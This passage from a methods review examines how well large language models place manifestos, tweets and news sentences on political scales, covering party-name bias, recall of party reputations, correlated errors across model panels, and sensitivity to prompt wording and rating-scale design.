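The observed 0.49 is far below that, presumably mostly because what parties publish differs from what experts know about them.

Newer models won't fix this by analysing the text more accurately. If one did match the experts on decentralisation from the manifesto alone, a researcher should suspect that it was using information about the party from its training data.

### Short texts, news articles and the political centre

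Single sentences are harder to classify than manifestos. Ncib compared model labels for 13,304 sentences on economic policy with the labels most of the experts had chosen. He used the F1 score. For each label, it combines the share of the model's uses of the label that were correct with the share of sentences belonging under that label that the model found. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Left-wing | Neutral | Right-wing |
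|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

An F1 of 0.66 means roughly that the experts gave a different label to a third of the sentences GPT-4o called left-wing, and that GPT-4o missed a third of those the experts called left-wing. Its overall positions for the same manifestos still correlated with the experts' at 0.97.

Many of the disagreements are over sentences that people would also classify differently. One manifesto promises, "We will give patients more choice." The experts and GPT-4o called this right-wing, while Gemini called it left-wing. In British politics, choice in health care often means competition between providers, but a reader has to know that already. Gemini also labelled "Cutting subsidies" left-wing, which is harder to defend.

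Models have particular trouble with moderate texts. Gemini's score for neutral sentences was well below its scores for the other two labels, and adding examples to the prompt raised it only to 0.46. GPT-4o's F1 on neutral sentences was 0.64 when measured against experts' labels but 0.28 against those of ordinary readers, so the two groups evidently disagreed about what counts as neutral.

The models' scores also seem to match the experts' less well for whole manifestos near the centre, but the evidence is thin. GPT-4o's positions correlated with the experts' at only 0.09 among Conservative manifestos, which Ncib describes as less polarised than the other two parties', and at 0.98 among Labour's. Gemini's correlation was 0.82 for the Conservatives but −0.21 for the Liberal Democrats. Each of these figures is based on six manifestos, which is too few to conclude much about any one party. With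 that sample size, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.78 to 0.84. GPT-4o's correlation with the crowd's ratings of the same Conservative manifestos was 0.84.

Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg (2024), in *Large language models as a substitute for human experts*, compared GPT-4 with expert coders on tweets and news articles from the United States, Chile, Germany and Italy. GPT-4 matched the experts up to 95 per cent of the time, but did worse on the longer news articles. That figure is the best result across four tasks, which included deciding whether a text was political at all, so it shouldn't be quoted as an accuracy for ideology. When runs of GPT-4 disagreed, having an expert decide improved the results.

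Length is probably only part of the reason, since manifestos are far longer than news articles and models do well on them once researchers split or summarise them. A manifesto argues for one party's position throughout, while a news article may quote several sides and take none. Puschmann and Meyer (2026), in *Gaging LLMs’ strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*, also found that task difficulty matters a great deal. They compared five classification models with 36,320 human coding decisions on three tasks, from spotting political content to detecting a news article's stance on climate policies and movements.

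In *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues found that models reproduced experts' annotations of Spanish news articles more accurately than outsourced human coders did, especially when the task required understanding context. One of their five tasks was to identify political criticism, which is related to ideology but doesn't place a text on a scale.

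Ncib also fine-tuned a small model called POLITICS on manifesto sentences and tested it on an unfamiliar kind of text, speeches in the House of Commons. Its F1 score fell from 0.49 to 0.26 for right-wing sentences and from 0.66 to 0.51 for left-wing ones.

A model can be more accurate than experts at identifying a politician's political affiliation, because the correct answer is on record. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, tested this using single messages on X from politicians in 11 countries. GPT-4 was more accurate than both expert coders and classifiers trained for the task. This is strong evidence that models can detect political signals in very short texts, but weaker evidence about position scores, because party labels are coarse.

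### Languages other than English

Agreement with expert coders appears to drop only slightly outside English, at least for large models and European languages. Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg describe the drop for GPT-4 as very slight. Benoit and colleagues got their high correlations from manifestos in 21 languages, and found that translating a manifesto into English before summarising it tended to lower agreement with experts.

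The choice of model mattered more. On the European Parliament speeches, Le Mens and Gallego found that GPT-4o clearly outperformed the best open models of mid-2024, and that some models did better in some languages than in others. Such differences between languages can distort comparative work even when the overall correlation is high, because an apparent difference between two countries' parties may come from how well the model handles each language. None of these three studies included an Asian or African language.

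### Why averages agree better than single texts

GPT-4o can get a third of the sentences wrong and still rank manifestos almost perfectly because most of its mistakes cancel out. Suppose a sentence's score is the manifesto's true position plus an error, where the error also covers the fact that even a radical manifesto contains some mild sentences. If the errors are independent, averaging n sentences divides their variance by n, and the correlation between the average and the true position is

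r = 1 / √(1 + k/n)

where k is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the true positions. If k is 4, so that the errors are much larger than the differences between manifestos, a single sentence's score correlates with the true position at only 0.45. The average of ten sentences reaches 0.85, and of a hundred, 0.98. Ncib's manifestos had about 740 economic sentences each. With that many, even a poor reader of sentences could produce an excellent ranking of manifestos, provided that its errors were independent. If a model took every mention of "choice" to be left-wing, averaging would not remove the mistake.

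Pooling parties raises correlations for another reason. Imagine that Democrats' tweets average 25 on a scale from 0 to 100 and Republicans' tweets average 75, with a standard deviation of 15 within each party. A model that gave every Democrat's tweets one score and every Republican's another would have a correlation of 0.86 with the true positions, even though its scores would not distinguish one Democrat from another. This is why correlations within parties are much more informative, and why GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.92 for all tweets to 0.68 for Democrats' tweets.

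A correlation of 0.68 still leaves most of the error in classifying a single text. The typical error after using a score with correlation r is √(1 − r²) times the error from ignoring the score, and at 0.68 that factor is 0.73. So for a tweet known to come from a Democrat, GPT-4o's score removes only about a quarter of the error from always guessing the average Democratic position. Some of the remaining error is noise in the crowd's ratings, but allowing for that raises the reduction only to roughly a third.

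Asking the same model about the same tweet twenty times won't help much either, because it will mostly repeat the same mistake. Its mistakes are more likely to vary across twenty different tweets by one senator.

A single human reader has similar difficulty, though, and usually does worse than the model. Le Mens and Gallego checked how well different scores predicted one randomly chosen person's rating of a tweet. Another person's rating correlated with it at 0.55, the average of 14 other people's at 0.72, and GPT-4o's score at 0.70, about as good as the average of seven people. Among Democrats' tweets alone, two people's ratings correlated at 0.20, and GPT-4o's score correlated with one person's rating at 0.34. Neither a single reader nor the model is much use for deciding which of two Democrats' tweets is further left.

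## Does high agreement show that the model judged the text?

A model can agree with country specialists about a party without reading anything the party has written. In *Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 only the names and countries of European parties. For each European Parliament election from 1979 to 2019, they asked it which party in every pair was more right-wing, and turned the answers into positions with a Bradley–Terry model. For 2009, these positions correlated at 0.78 with the Chapel Hill experts' placements, and the figure changed little from one election to the next.

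GPT-3.5 had no text to judge, so it must have relied on what it had learned about the parties in training. A model that scores a manifesto or a tweet may do the same if it can identify the author. Using several models doesn't solve this, because models with similar training data can reproduce the same information and make the same mistakes.

### Reputation and the expert benchmark

The positions GPT-3.5 assigned to parties were closest to the experts' placements, a little further from voters' and furthest from the manifesto codes. Di Leo and colleagues conclude that the model captured parties' reputations more than their policies. Two newer models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, outperformed GPT-3.5 on the same task.

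The models probably hadn't memorised the experts' scores. Di Leo and colleagues searched ten years of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and found the survey data either missing or in formats that a model couldn't read. But a model could still match the experts' scores without judging the text if its training data included thousands of news articles that call a party far-right.

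A party's reputation also changes slowly. GPT-3.5 did as well on elections held after its training data ended as on earlier ones, but this may only be because most parties stay roughly where they were. It was no better than existing measures at tracking how a party moved between elections.

This kind of recall can improve a model's agreement with expert surveys because the surveys partly measure reputation. When a radical party publishes a bland manifesto, a model that ignored the text and recalled the party would match the experts better than one that scored the text carefully. A study that compares manifesto scores with an expert survey should therefore also report the same model's results from party names alone. Benoit and colleagues found correlations of about 0.9 for manifestos, which is higher than 0.78, but the two studies used different models, parties and scales, so the difference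 doesn't show how much the manifesto text added.

### The same statement under different party names

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested whether a party's name still affects a model's classification when the model has a text to read. They repeated an experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2018), who took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian manifestos and removed all references to the party. Ten human coders then saw each statement either without a party or with one of four party names, chosen at random. For example, the "We" in "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could become "We Greens" or "We Social Democrats".

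Vallejo Vera and Driggers had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B label all five versions of every statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration. They ran each model ten times and used its most frequent label for each version. The table shows how each name changed the probability of each label, in percentage points, compared with no name.

| Party named | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
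|---|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | −2.2 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

The People's Party figures and the −1.3 were calculated from the study's published coefficients. The People's Party effect is not statistically significant in this analysis, but it is in versions that allow for differences between statements.

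These shifts accumulate when a researcher calculates positions from labels. The same coefficients imply that, with no party named, the models would call about 42 per cent of the statements positive and 33 per cent negative. Ncib's log-ratio formula, applied to positive and negative labels, gives the 200 statements a position of 0.25. The position is 0.94 with the Greens' name attached and −0.65 with the Freedom Party's. The names alone produce this gap of about 1.6, which is as large as the gap between a text with equal numbers of positive and negative statements and one with five positive statements for every negative one. Adding more statements wouldn't reduce the gap, because a name shifts them all in the same direction.

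### Are models more sensitive to names than people are?

The human coders reacted to names too, but only to those of the Greens and the Freedom Party. The Greens' name raised the probability that a person would choose "positive" for a statement of average positivity by 22 points. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers calculated the models' shift in the same way, it was 45.6 points. The models' 13.9 points can't be compared directly with the human 22, because it averages over all the statements, including some so clear that a name would hardly affect them.

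Some of that difference may be noise, because ten people who disagree with each other produce less consistent labels than a majority vote over ten runs of one model, and inconsistency makes an effect look smaller on this measure. *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), the published version of the study, gives some simpler comparisons. When the Freedom Party's name was added to statements that had seemed negative without a party name, people called them negative 80 per cent of the time and the models nearly always did. When the Social Democrats' name was added, GPT-4o changed 18 per cent of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative, while people changed theirs in both directions at similar rates.

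Telling the models to disregard the party didn't stop party names from shifting the labels. The Greens' and Social Democrats' names had a slightly larger effect with the instruction than without it. Researchers who don't want party names to affect the labels should delete them from the text.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers also tested another 200 statements on a range of less divisive issues, drawn from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, and found that the party name made no systematic difference to the models' classifications. The models seem to rely on a party's name mainly when people have firm expectations about where that party stands.

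Using the name can be reasonable. The study's example is "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could mean opposite things from different parties. A researcher who wants to know what the party meant should probably let the model see the name. But if the question is whether the Freedom Party has softened its position, or whether one of its members disagrees with the leadership, the name biases the answer towards no.

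### Evidence from newer models

The closest test on a newer model measured support for a message, not the message's ideological position. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) took 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties and replaced the leaders' and parties' names with placeholders. They showed each post to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, either with no author or under each leader's name. They had the model play 791 invented citizens and answer whether each would support the message.

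On a scale from −1 to 1, average support fell by 0.10 when the prompt named Pedro Sánchez, the Socialist leader, or Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the centre-right People's Party, and by 0.19 when it named Santiago Abascal of the radical-right Vox. A speaker's name therefore still affects how gpt-oss-20b, which is newer than the 2024 models, responds to identical text, but this experiment can't show whether it would also have placed the posts further right under Abascal's name.

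Yeste and colleagues also review work that is closer to classification. Park and Kim (2025) found that a news outlet's name shifts a model's rating of an otherwise unchanged article towards the outlet's known leaning. Elbouanani and colleagues (2025) found that changing the politician named in a sentence changes the sentiment label, though less so when the names are fictional.

Even with names removed, a model can classify an article by its topic instead of its argument. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes a tool that uses GPT models to rate the political lean of news articles. The models tended to associate climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argued. An article in favour of more immigration could therefore get a Republican label.

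### Tweets that GPT-4 could not have memorised

In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego guarded against recall by using new texts. Their 899 tweets came from members of the Congress that first met in January 2023, and the training data of the GPT-4 version they used ended in September 2021. The prompt identified the writer only as a member of Congress. GPT-4's scores still correlated with the crowd's ratings at 0.90. Recall is harder to rule out for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which had training data from late 2023.

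This means GPT-4 could not have memorised the tweets or their ratings. It could still have guessed the author's party from the wording and returned a typical position for that party, which is enough to produce a high overall correlation.

Guessing the author's party can also raise the correlations within each party. A model that only estimates the party will give a less left-wing score to a Democrat's tweet that sounds less like a typical Democrat's. The fine-tuned BERT model had learned only to predict the party, yet its correlations were 0.44 among Democrats' tweets and 0.56 among Republicans'. GPT-4's were nearly 0.7 in both parties, so it was probably doing more than guessing, although some of the gap arises because GPT-4 skipped 285 tweets that BERT scored.

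### Removing party names from manifesto summaries

Benoit and colleagues tested for recall more directly. They removed party names and abbreviations from their manifesto summaries and had GPT-4o score them again, without worked examples. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99, and Benoit and colleagues concluded that the names had no meaningful influence.

Slightly more than half of the summaries contained no names, so their text hadn't changed, but this doesn't fully account for the overall correlation of 0.99. If 45 per cent of the summaries changed and the rest kept exactly the same scores, the changed ones would still need a correlation of about 0.98 to produce that figure, assuming a similar spread of scores in both groups.

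A more serious limitation is that the names were removed only after the models had read the full manifestos and written the summaries. If knowledge of the party influenced a summary, as it may have when GPT-4o inferred positions that a manifesto didn't state, deleting the name afterwards wouldn't undo that influence. Removing the names from the manifestos first would be better, although a model might still recognise a party from its slogans or its leader's record.

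Benoit and colleagues also point to decentralisation, where the models' scores matched the experts' poorly. Models repeating the experts' scores from memory should have matched them on every issue. This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised the survey, but weaker evidence that they weren't using parties' reputations. A party's position on immigration is usually much better known than its position on regional government, so a model relying on reputation would also match the experts better on immigration.

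They also asked the models about this. Gemini replied that it would base its answers on the manifesto and wouldn't recall specific survey scores. This reply is weak evidence, because a model's account of how it reaches its answers may be wrong.

### Do the two findings conflict?

The Austrian experiment found large effects from party names, while the manifesto study found almost none. The length of the texts probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a party's name suggests a position of 6 and the text suggests 4. An ideal reader would combine them as

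position = w × 6 + (1 − w) × 4

where w is the weight on the name. If the uncertainty of the name is 1 point and that of the text is s points, then

w = s² / (s² + 1)

A single vague sentence might leave an uncertainty of 1.5 points, in which case the name has a weight of 0.69 and the combined position is 5.4. A detailed summary might leave only 0.3 points, so the weight falls to 0.08 and the position to 4.2. Language models may not combine information this way, but the example shows how the same tendency can have a large effect on a sentence and a negligible one on a summary.

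The two studies also changed the names differently. Benoit and colleagues removed true names, which usually suggest the same position as the summary. In the Austrian experiment, at least three of the four names on every statement were false, and many of them suggested a position that conflicted with the statement.

Finally, the manifesto study compared scores by correlation, which can miss a name effect altogether. If names pushed every party a quarter further from the middle of a 1-to-7 scale, parties at 2, 3, 5 and 6 would move to 1.5, 2.75, 5.25 and 6.5. The two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, even though the distance between the outermost parties had grown from 4 points to 5. The Austrian names had roughly this effect, since they moved left-wing parties' statements one way and right-wing parties' statements the other.

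So the results are compatible, and names are probably a minor problem for detailed summaries. A stricter test would put the Freedom Party's name on the Greens' summary and measure how many points the score changes. Clear wording may not always prevent a text's attribution from affecting the result. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 per cent to 0 when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government. The statement was clear, although the experiment measured the model's agreement with it rather than how the model classified its position.

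### Nine models place Middle Eastern parties

When there is no benchmark, researchers often rely on agreement among models. Gara did this for 80 parties in 15 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. In June 2026, nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.7-Plus, placed the parties on up to 16 dimensions, each scored from −10 to 10. They did this from memory, with a written definition of each dimension. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.86, the same as when the panel had only five models.

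The definitions account for some of the agreement. Gara had Gemini and Grok score a set of positions first without the definitions, then with them. The scores moved by 1.8 points on average, and 19 per cent moved by at least 3 points. The average gap between the two models' scores fell from 2.81 points to 2.50, and their correlation rose from 0.81 to 0.89. A comparison of eight models on 204 positions showed a similar narrowing.

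One model had scored Israel's Likud party at +4 on commitment to liberal democracy, apparently because the party takes part in elections. After the definition specified that conduct in power also counts, the score fell to −3. Gara regards most of the large score changes as corrections of this sort. But the narrower spread of scores doesn't by itself show that the models became more accurate, because they may only have followed what the definition suggested.

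The models' disagreements were often more revealing. On whether a party supports or opposes "the regime", five models put the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham at −9 or −10, and four put it between +7 and +8. They agreed that the group overthrew the Ba'athist government and now governs Syria, but some scored its attitude to the old regime and others its attitude to the new one. The average of the nine scores is about −2, a nearly neutral position that no model chose. The median is −9, but it would jump to about +7 if one of the five models that gave negative scores changed its interpretation.

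The Tunisian party Ennahda caused a similar split because it opposes President Kais Saied's current order but defends the constitutional order that followed the 2011 revolution. Gara had three language models classify the reasons for disagreement in the 22 most divided cases about the regime. The models attributed 64 per cent to interpretation, 18 per cent to conflicting facts and 18 per cent to confusion about the definition. Deciding which order counts as the regime is a political judgment that pooling more models can't settle.

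The models' disagreement over sectarian power-sharing resembles the party-name problem. Some appeared to score Hezbollah on its reputation as a sectarian organisation, and others on its stated opposition to sectarian quotas.

### Agreement without human validation

No independent human coders have checked the panel's scores. The only human ratings are Gara's own, and he also wrote the definitions the models received. He acknowledges that the models may agree with him only because his definitions conveyed his views.

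In a small pilot, one model used cited documents to rescore 117 positions it had first scored from memory. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.65 and differed by 3.7 points on average, compared with an average gap of about 2 points between one model and the rest of the panel. Some of the difference may come from parties whose documents don't match their conduct, so the pilot doesn't show which set of scores is better. It does show that close agreement between models scoring from memory is weak evidence of how they would score the documents.

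The reason is clearer if each score has three components:

score = true position + shared error + individual error

Errors made by a single model lower alpha, but errors shared by all the models don't, because they shift every model's score in the same direction. If alpha is 0.86, roughly 86 per cent of the variation in the scores is common to the models, but the scores don't show how much of that shared variation is error. The table gives the correlation between the panel's average and the true positions under different assumptions, in each case supposing that the shared errors are unrelated to the true positions.

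| Share of the common variation that is true | Nine models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Three quarters | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Half | 0.70 | 0.71 |

An alpha of 0.86 is compatible with every row. Adding 91 models makes almost no difference, since averaging removes only the individual errors.

### Why models are not independent raters

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If English-language coverage routinely misdescribes a Lebanese party, all nine models may have learned the same wrong description. Gara compared the five models built in the United States with the four built in China. On every dimension, models from different countries disagreed by at most 0.3 points more than models from the same country. This comparison gives no sign of a specifically American or Chinese bias, but it can't reveal an error that all nine share.

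Where the right answers are available, researchers can measure shared errors directly. If the errors of k raters have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth this many independent raters:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models on a labelling task outside politics. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent raters. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6 independent raters. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the items (5.1 per cent). Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average.

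Using different models reduces the overlap in their errors but leaves much of it in place. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models that chose between pairs of answers provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The shared errors persisted across model families and prompt styles. Two versions of Qwen that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

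Even a different type of system may not provide an independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two models, including JEV, that return probabilities instead of text. The two types agreed with each other more than with human labels, and often made the same errors. Similar training might explain this, but so might an overly literal reading of the instructions or unstated conventions among the human raters. Shared errors are a particular problem when one model checks another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself.

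None of these four studies of shared errors measured ideology, so their figures don't apply directly to political scores. But they show that agreement among several models can be much weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

### Choosing judges with different leanings

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model Grok writes. The study tried to reduce shared political bias by choosing four models with different reported leanings: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5. The models rated both encyclopedias' articles about 1,394 politicians on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to 2 (strongly biased in favour). The study took the politicians' ideology from experts' ratings of their parties, so the models didn't also decide who counted as right-wing.

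All four judges rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. Grok's rating is the most persuasive because any bias towards its own articles would probably have pushed it the other way. But its ratings were on average only slightly further from neutral for Grokipedia (0.42) than for Wikipedia (0.38). Claude's averages were 0.95 and 0.71.

The judges differed greatly in strictness. DeepSeek called 87 per cent of the articles neutral and Claude only 25 per cent, and alpha for the panel was 0.40. Vlahos and colleagues conclude that the judges largely agreed on direction, because the ratings were within one point of each other 88 per cent of the time. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, since three of the judges called most articles neutral and a neutral rating is within one point of every rating except the two extremes.

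It isn't clear how diverse the panel was, either. Some studies place Grok on the right, while others place it with the left-leaning majority of models. Models with different political leanings can still share other errors. All four have presumably learned from Wikipedia, for instance, and may treat its style as the standard for neutral writing. The prompt also defined neutrality in terms close to Wikipedia's policy. When Vlahos and colleagues removed that definition for 100 pairs of articles, 86 per cent of the ratings stayed the same. But changing the prompt couldn't remove any preference the models had acquired in training.

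The study's design protects against ratings based on information outside the text better than its choice of judges does. Each politician has an article in both encyclopedias, so Vlahos and colleagues could subtract one rating from the other. If a judge rates both articles about a far-right minister half a point too high because of what it learned about the minister in training, the error cancels out. On this measure, Grokipedia was relatively more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, and Wikipedia to those from parties that support LGBT equality. *Media Bias Detector* similarly recommends comparing articles about the same event.

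Subtraction can't remove an error that affects the two encyclopedias differently, such as a preference for Wikipedia's style. It also can't show how many articles are biased, because that depends on each judge's threshold for bias. Vlahos and colleagues haven't yet compared the ratings with those of human readers, so it isn't known whether Claude's 25 per cent or DeepSeek's 87 per cent is closer to what people would call neutral.

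## How much do scores change with the prompt, the scale and the model?

Claude and DeepSeek judged the same encyclopedia articles very differently. Rerunning the same prompt, rewording it or using a different rating scale may also change a text's score.

Studies can find both stable and unstable scores, because parties can keep their order while many individual sentences change category. When Benoit and colleagues re-ran their manifesto study after three months, most of the positions hardly changed. But in a test of newer models, changing one feature of the rating scale moved about one news sentence in seven into another political category.

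### Running the same prompt again

Most software picks a model's answer partly at random, using the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives "left" a probability of 0.60 and "right" 0.40, it answers "left" 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98 per cent of the time at 0.1. But if the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, it answers "left" only 60 per cent of the time even at 0.1. A low temperature therefore makes a model answer consistently on most texts, but not on those where the top probabilities are nearly equal.

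At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely answer, but answers can still vary between runs. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) explain in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* that the chips that run a model do many calculations in parallel and with limited precision, so the probabilities can differ slightly from run to run, which is enough to reverse a near tie. Benoit and colleagues set the temperature to 0, fixed the random seed where they could, and still saw small changes in some models' answers.

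To measure this variation, Barrie and colleagues treat each run as a separate human coder and calculate Krippendorff's alpha across the runs, which they call a prompt stability score. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo 30 times, at a temperature of 0.1, on up to 500 texts for each of twelve tasks. Two of the tasks used British manifestos. In one, the model classified each text as left-wing or right-wing, and in the other it rated the text's ideology on a scale from 1 to 10.

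Most tasks were highly stable, and the 1-to-10 task was among the most stable. This may be partly because alpha gives little weight to small numerical differences but counts every change of label in full. The least stable task was predicting how Americans voted from short profiles that left out their party and ideology, which gave the model little information.

### Rewording the prompt

Barrie and colleagues also measured stability across wordings. They used a separate model, PEGASUS, to paraphrase each prompt ten times at each of 25 settings, which produced anything from close rewordings to paraphrases that could lose the original meaning. They then calculated alpha across the prompts, with 0.8 as a rough guide to good agreement.

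On seven of the twelve tasks, the score dropped below 0.8 or fluctuated a lot even with fairly mild rewording of the prompt. These included judging the tone of news articles and deciding whether a tweet was for or against Donald Trump. Neither of the manifesto tasks was among them. In the two tasks that sorted survey answers by political issue, much of the apparent instability came from model outputs in the wrong format, and removing those outputs raised the scores sharply.

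Stability also depended on the model. On the left-or-right manifesto task, the small open model DeepSeek-R1 8B was less consistent than GPT-4o when the same prompt was repeated, and its consistency fell much faster as the wording changed.

Benoit and colleagues tested nine versions of their scoring prompt. Each version combined one of three descriptions of the model, such as "You are highly intelligent", with one of three encouragements, such as "This will be fun!" Three models used all nine versions to score 16 manifestos on six issues, which gave 2,592 scores. Only 157 of them, or 6 per cent, differed from the score that most versions gave, nearly always by one point on the seven-point scale. So two versions picked at random would disagree on at most about 12 per cent of the scores, and would differ on average by no more than about 0.02 of the scale's length.

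That test covered only wording that shouldn't matter. Some more substantial choices did affect the results:

- When a single prompt asked for a summary of all six issues, the results depended somewhat on the order of the issues. Decentralisation originally came last, and its summaries were shorter and sometimes cut off.
- More detailed descriptions of the issues in the summary prompt tended to lower agreement with the experts, perhaps because the models skipped relevant passages that the descriptions didn't cover.
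- An 11-point scale that described only its two ends did worse than the seven-point scale, which described every point.

Wording had a larger effect in *Prompt Selection Matters* (Abraham, Arnal and Marie, 2025), which tested five handwritten prompts for each task on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The F1 score ranged from 47.1 to 52.8 per cent on 10,000 news articles labelled left, centre or right, and from 70.7 to 73.9 per cent on 10,000 Reddit posts from liberal and conservative forums. The prompt that told the model to pretend to be a political analyst scored lowest on both tasks, and the shortest prompt scored highest on the news articles.

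The version of F1 in this study equals the percentage of correct labels, so the best and worst prompts must have given different labels to at least 5.7 per cent of the news articles. The true figure is probably much higher, since the worst prompt may have correctly labelled some articles that the best prompt got wrong.

Abraham and colleagues also had the model improve the prompts. In each round, their program tested eight versions on 400 labelled texts, kept the best two and asked the model to rephrase them. After 15 rounds, the winning prompts scored 55.4 per cent on the news articles and 74.4 per cent on the Reddit posts, only slightly better than the best handwritten ones.

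GPT-3.5 Turbo is far weaker than current models, and the comparison of GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1 8B suggests that more capable models are less sensitive to wording. Researchers can cheaply check how much wording matters for their own task. Barrie and colleagues' full set of tests cost about $158, and a random 2 per cent of the data was enough to recover the basic pattern for most datasets.

*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends a similar check on a subset of the data and describes it as a shortcut that needs no validation procedure. Barrie and colleagues are more cautious, and I think they are right to be. They would still compare the labels with a benchmark after establishing stability, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every version of a prompt.

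### Changing the numbers on the scale

Researchers use many different rating scales, often without explaining why. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, kept the rest of the prompt the same and changed only the scale. They tested 16 designs, which covered every combination of three features:

- format: whole numbers only, or decimals too
- range: 3, 5, 11 or 21 points
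- sign: centred on zero, such as −5 to 5, or without negative numbers, such as 0 to 10

Five models scored 1,700 sentences from eight American news outlets for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash.

To compare the scales, Jo and colleagues first converted every score to a number z between 0 and 1:

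z = (score − lowest point) / (highest point − lowest point)

They then calculated two measures of sensitivity for each pair of scales, s and t, over N texts:

numerical sensitivity = 1/N × the sum of |z on scale s − z on scale t|

semantic sensitivity = 1/N × the number of texts in different categories on s and t

For political leaning, the categories are left (below 1/3), centre (from 1/3 to 2/3) and right (above 2/3). Jo and colleagues compared two scales only when they differed in a single feature, which gave 40 pairs.

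Suppose a model gives a sentence a 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The first score converts to (2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.25, which is left. The second converts to 4/10, or 0.40, which is centre. The converted scores differ by 0.15 and put the same sentence in different categories.

Rounding alone can cause this. A rater who placed the sentence at 0.36 both times and rounded to the nearest whole number on each scale would also answer 2 and 4.

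The table shows the average results across all three tasks.

| Feature changed | Average change in z | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

The figures for political leaning alone are lower. Between 13 and 15 per cent of the news sentences changed category, depending on the feature, compared with 8 to 10 per cent of the film reviews and 29 to 40 per cent of the comments.

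Toxicity raises the average a great deal, probably because it has no opposite. On decimal scales that included negative numbers, the models put about half of the comments in the most toxic category, compared with 12 to 22 per cent on decimal scales without them. The models seem to have treated zero, not the lowest number, as "not toxic". Left and right are opposites, so a scale centred on zero suits ideological position better.

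The numbers on a scale affect people's answers too. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, although the ends were described the same way on both scales.

#### Is it only rounding?

Rounding could explain most of the effect on short scales but not on long ones. If texts were equally common at every point of the scale, switching from decimals to whole numbers would have these effects through rounding alone:

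| Scale | Change in z from rounding | Observed change in z | Category changes from rounding | Observed category changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.125 | 0.146 | 17% | 18–20% |
| 21 points | 0.013 | 0.078 | 2% | 18–20% |

The comparison is rough, because the observed figures are averages across the three tasks and real texts are not spread evenly along the scale. But rounding can't account for a shift of 0.078 on a 21-point scale. Models favour different numbers on different scales, and this heaping may explain part of the shift.

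Ordinary variation between runs may also explain some of the changes in category. Jo and colleagues ran the three open models at a temperature of 1 and compared results across different scales, but not across repeated runs on the same scale. Some of the sentences that changed category might therefore have done so on a second run with the same scale.

#### Clearer instructions and more reasoning

A detailed rubric did not make the scores more stable. For political leaning, each model using the rubric scored five aspects of the sentence before giving an overall score: partisan signals, economic policy, social and cultural values, government authority, and equality between groups. Adding the rubric changed sensitivity to each feature of the scale by no more than 0.007. For political leaning, the share of sentences that changed category rose slightly.

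Jo and colleagues had reasoned that a rubric should help if vague criteria caused the instability, but not if turning a judgment into a number caused it. The result supports the second explanation.

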